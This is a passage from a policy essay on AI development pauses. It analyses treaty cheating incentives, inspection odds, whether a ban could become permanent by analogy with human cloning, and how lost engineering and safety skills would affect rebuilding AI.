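The idea of a shrinking window is more convincing than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The example also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months, although that should shrink too. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first.

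Deterrence in this model requires only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, which is a more serious problem for anyone who fears extinction. That chance would deter a government with these payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing. If a treaty froze the stock of chips, which MIRI's draft would let the coalition do by limiting production, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking.

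### Could a pause become permanent?

A halt might last far longer if it changed what people wanted as well as what the law allowed. Scher and colleagues observe that most researchers want to obey the law and have jobs, so a ban on funding and publication could make dangerous work disreputable. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments. After a generation, a student with no teachers, employers or prizes in the field would probably study something else, and politicians would have grown up thinking the ban was normal.

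Human cloning shows that such a norm can hold for decades. Researchers announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. The know-how hasn't been forgotten, since companies routinely clone cattle and pets. The related norm against editing the genes of embryos has held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had altered, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The norm survived that breach because the two children posed no threat to anyone else, but a single breach of a ban on superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that left no chance to restore the ban.

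A pause can be permanent only if its yearly risk of failure keeps falling. A ban with a constant 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and it is certain to collapse eventually. If the yearly risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, the ban has a 49 per cent chance of lasting for ever, because the later risks add up to very little. Stronger norms could lower the risk, and so could the loss of skills, if each decade left fewer people able to attempt a breach. Cheaper computers and better algorithms would raise it.

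The main objection is that AI has much more to offer than a cloned child. Companies and armies would still want it, and Barnett expects growing dependence on AI to make restraint harder to agree to. Kokotajlo's group plans for a restart, and one participant in the discussion of Plan A understood the plan to assume that its treaty would eventually fall apart. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* accepts that people could in theory stay at their present level of technology indefinitely, but guesses that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". The paper opposes such a halt in any case, out of a desire for humanity's descendants to reach a future with smarter minds.

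These critics show that hardly anyone who has drafted a detailed proposal for a halt wants or expects it to be permanent, but they leave open whether culture could sustain a ban without draconian control.

### What forgetting would add

Forgetting would help most where other countries respond to a breach by stopping it. Under MIRI's draft, they could impose sanctions or, if those failed, disrupt the offending project. A longer rebuild time R would give inspectors more time to find the project. At Gan's lowest effective rate of inspection at the start of the pause, about 0.032 discoveries a month, a project that takes 12 months has a 32 per cent chance of being discovered. If the project must first spend two years relearning, the chance rises to 68 per cent, and if it must spend five, to 90 per cent. This assumes that inspectors are as likely to notice the relearning as the rest of the work,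 which is doubtful while a small team is still reading old papers and repairing code.

If a country responds to cheating by restarting its own work and racing, as in Gan's model, forgetting may not help at all. If both the cheat and the other country need an extra year to rebuild their skills, the response window is as long as before. It becomes shorter if the honest country has forgotten more than the cheat. A government that kept a reserve of trained engineers under another name would therefore have an advantage over one that had really let them go.

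Plan A would cause little forgetting, because research continues, everyone publishes their results, and the full pause lasts only five years. MIRI's draft would cause somewhat more, though engineers would stay in practice by working on medium-sized training runs. A government could add far more rebuild time by dismantling hardware than by waiting for people to forget. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. China's attempt to copy EUV machines suggests a similar figure. Scher and colleagues decided against decommissioning because they think monitoring can work and don't want to give up the benefits of existing AI.

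Safety expertise could fade too. Much of it comes from training models, examining them and seeing how they misbehave, so the people who know how to make AI safe are often the same people who know how to build it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the danger of every later model, and a promise about risk becomes harder to keep if that stock loses value. With the numbers in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each year of ordinary safety research cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe to 36 per cent of what it was, so three years would cut it to less than a twentieth. If researchers then lost half of that knowledge, the risk would be almost five times as high as if they had kept it.

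A halt long enough to erode the skills needed to build advanced AI could therefore leave developers slower to build AGI and worse at controlling it. Governments could reduce this danger by paying safety researchers to keep studying existing models, which MIRI's draft would permit. But those researchers might discover how to train better models, and they would retain practical knowledge that would have to be lost if the halt relied on forgetting.
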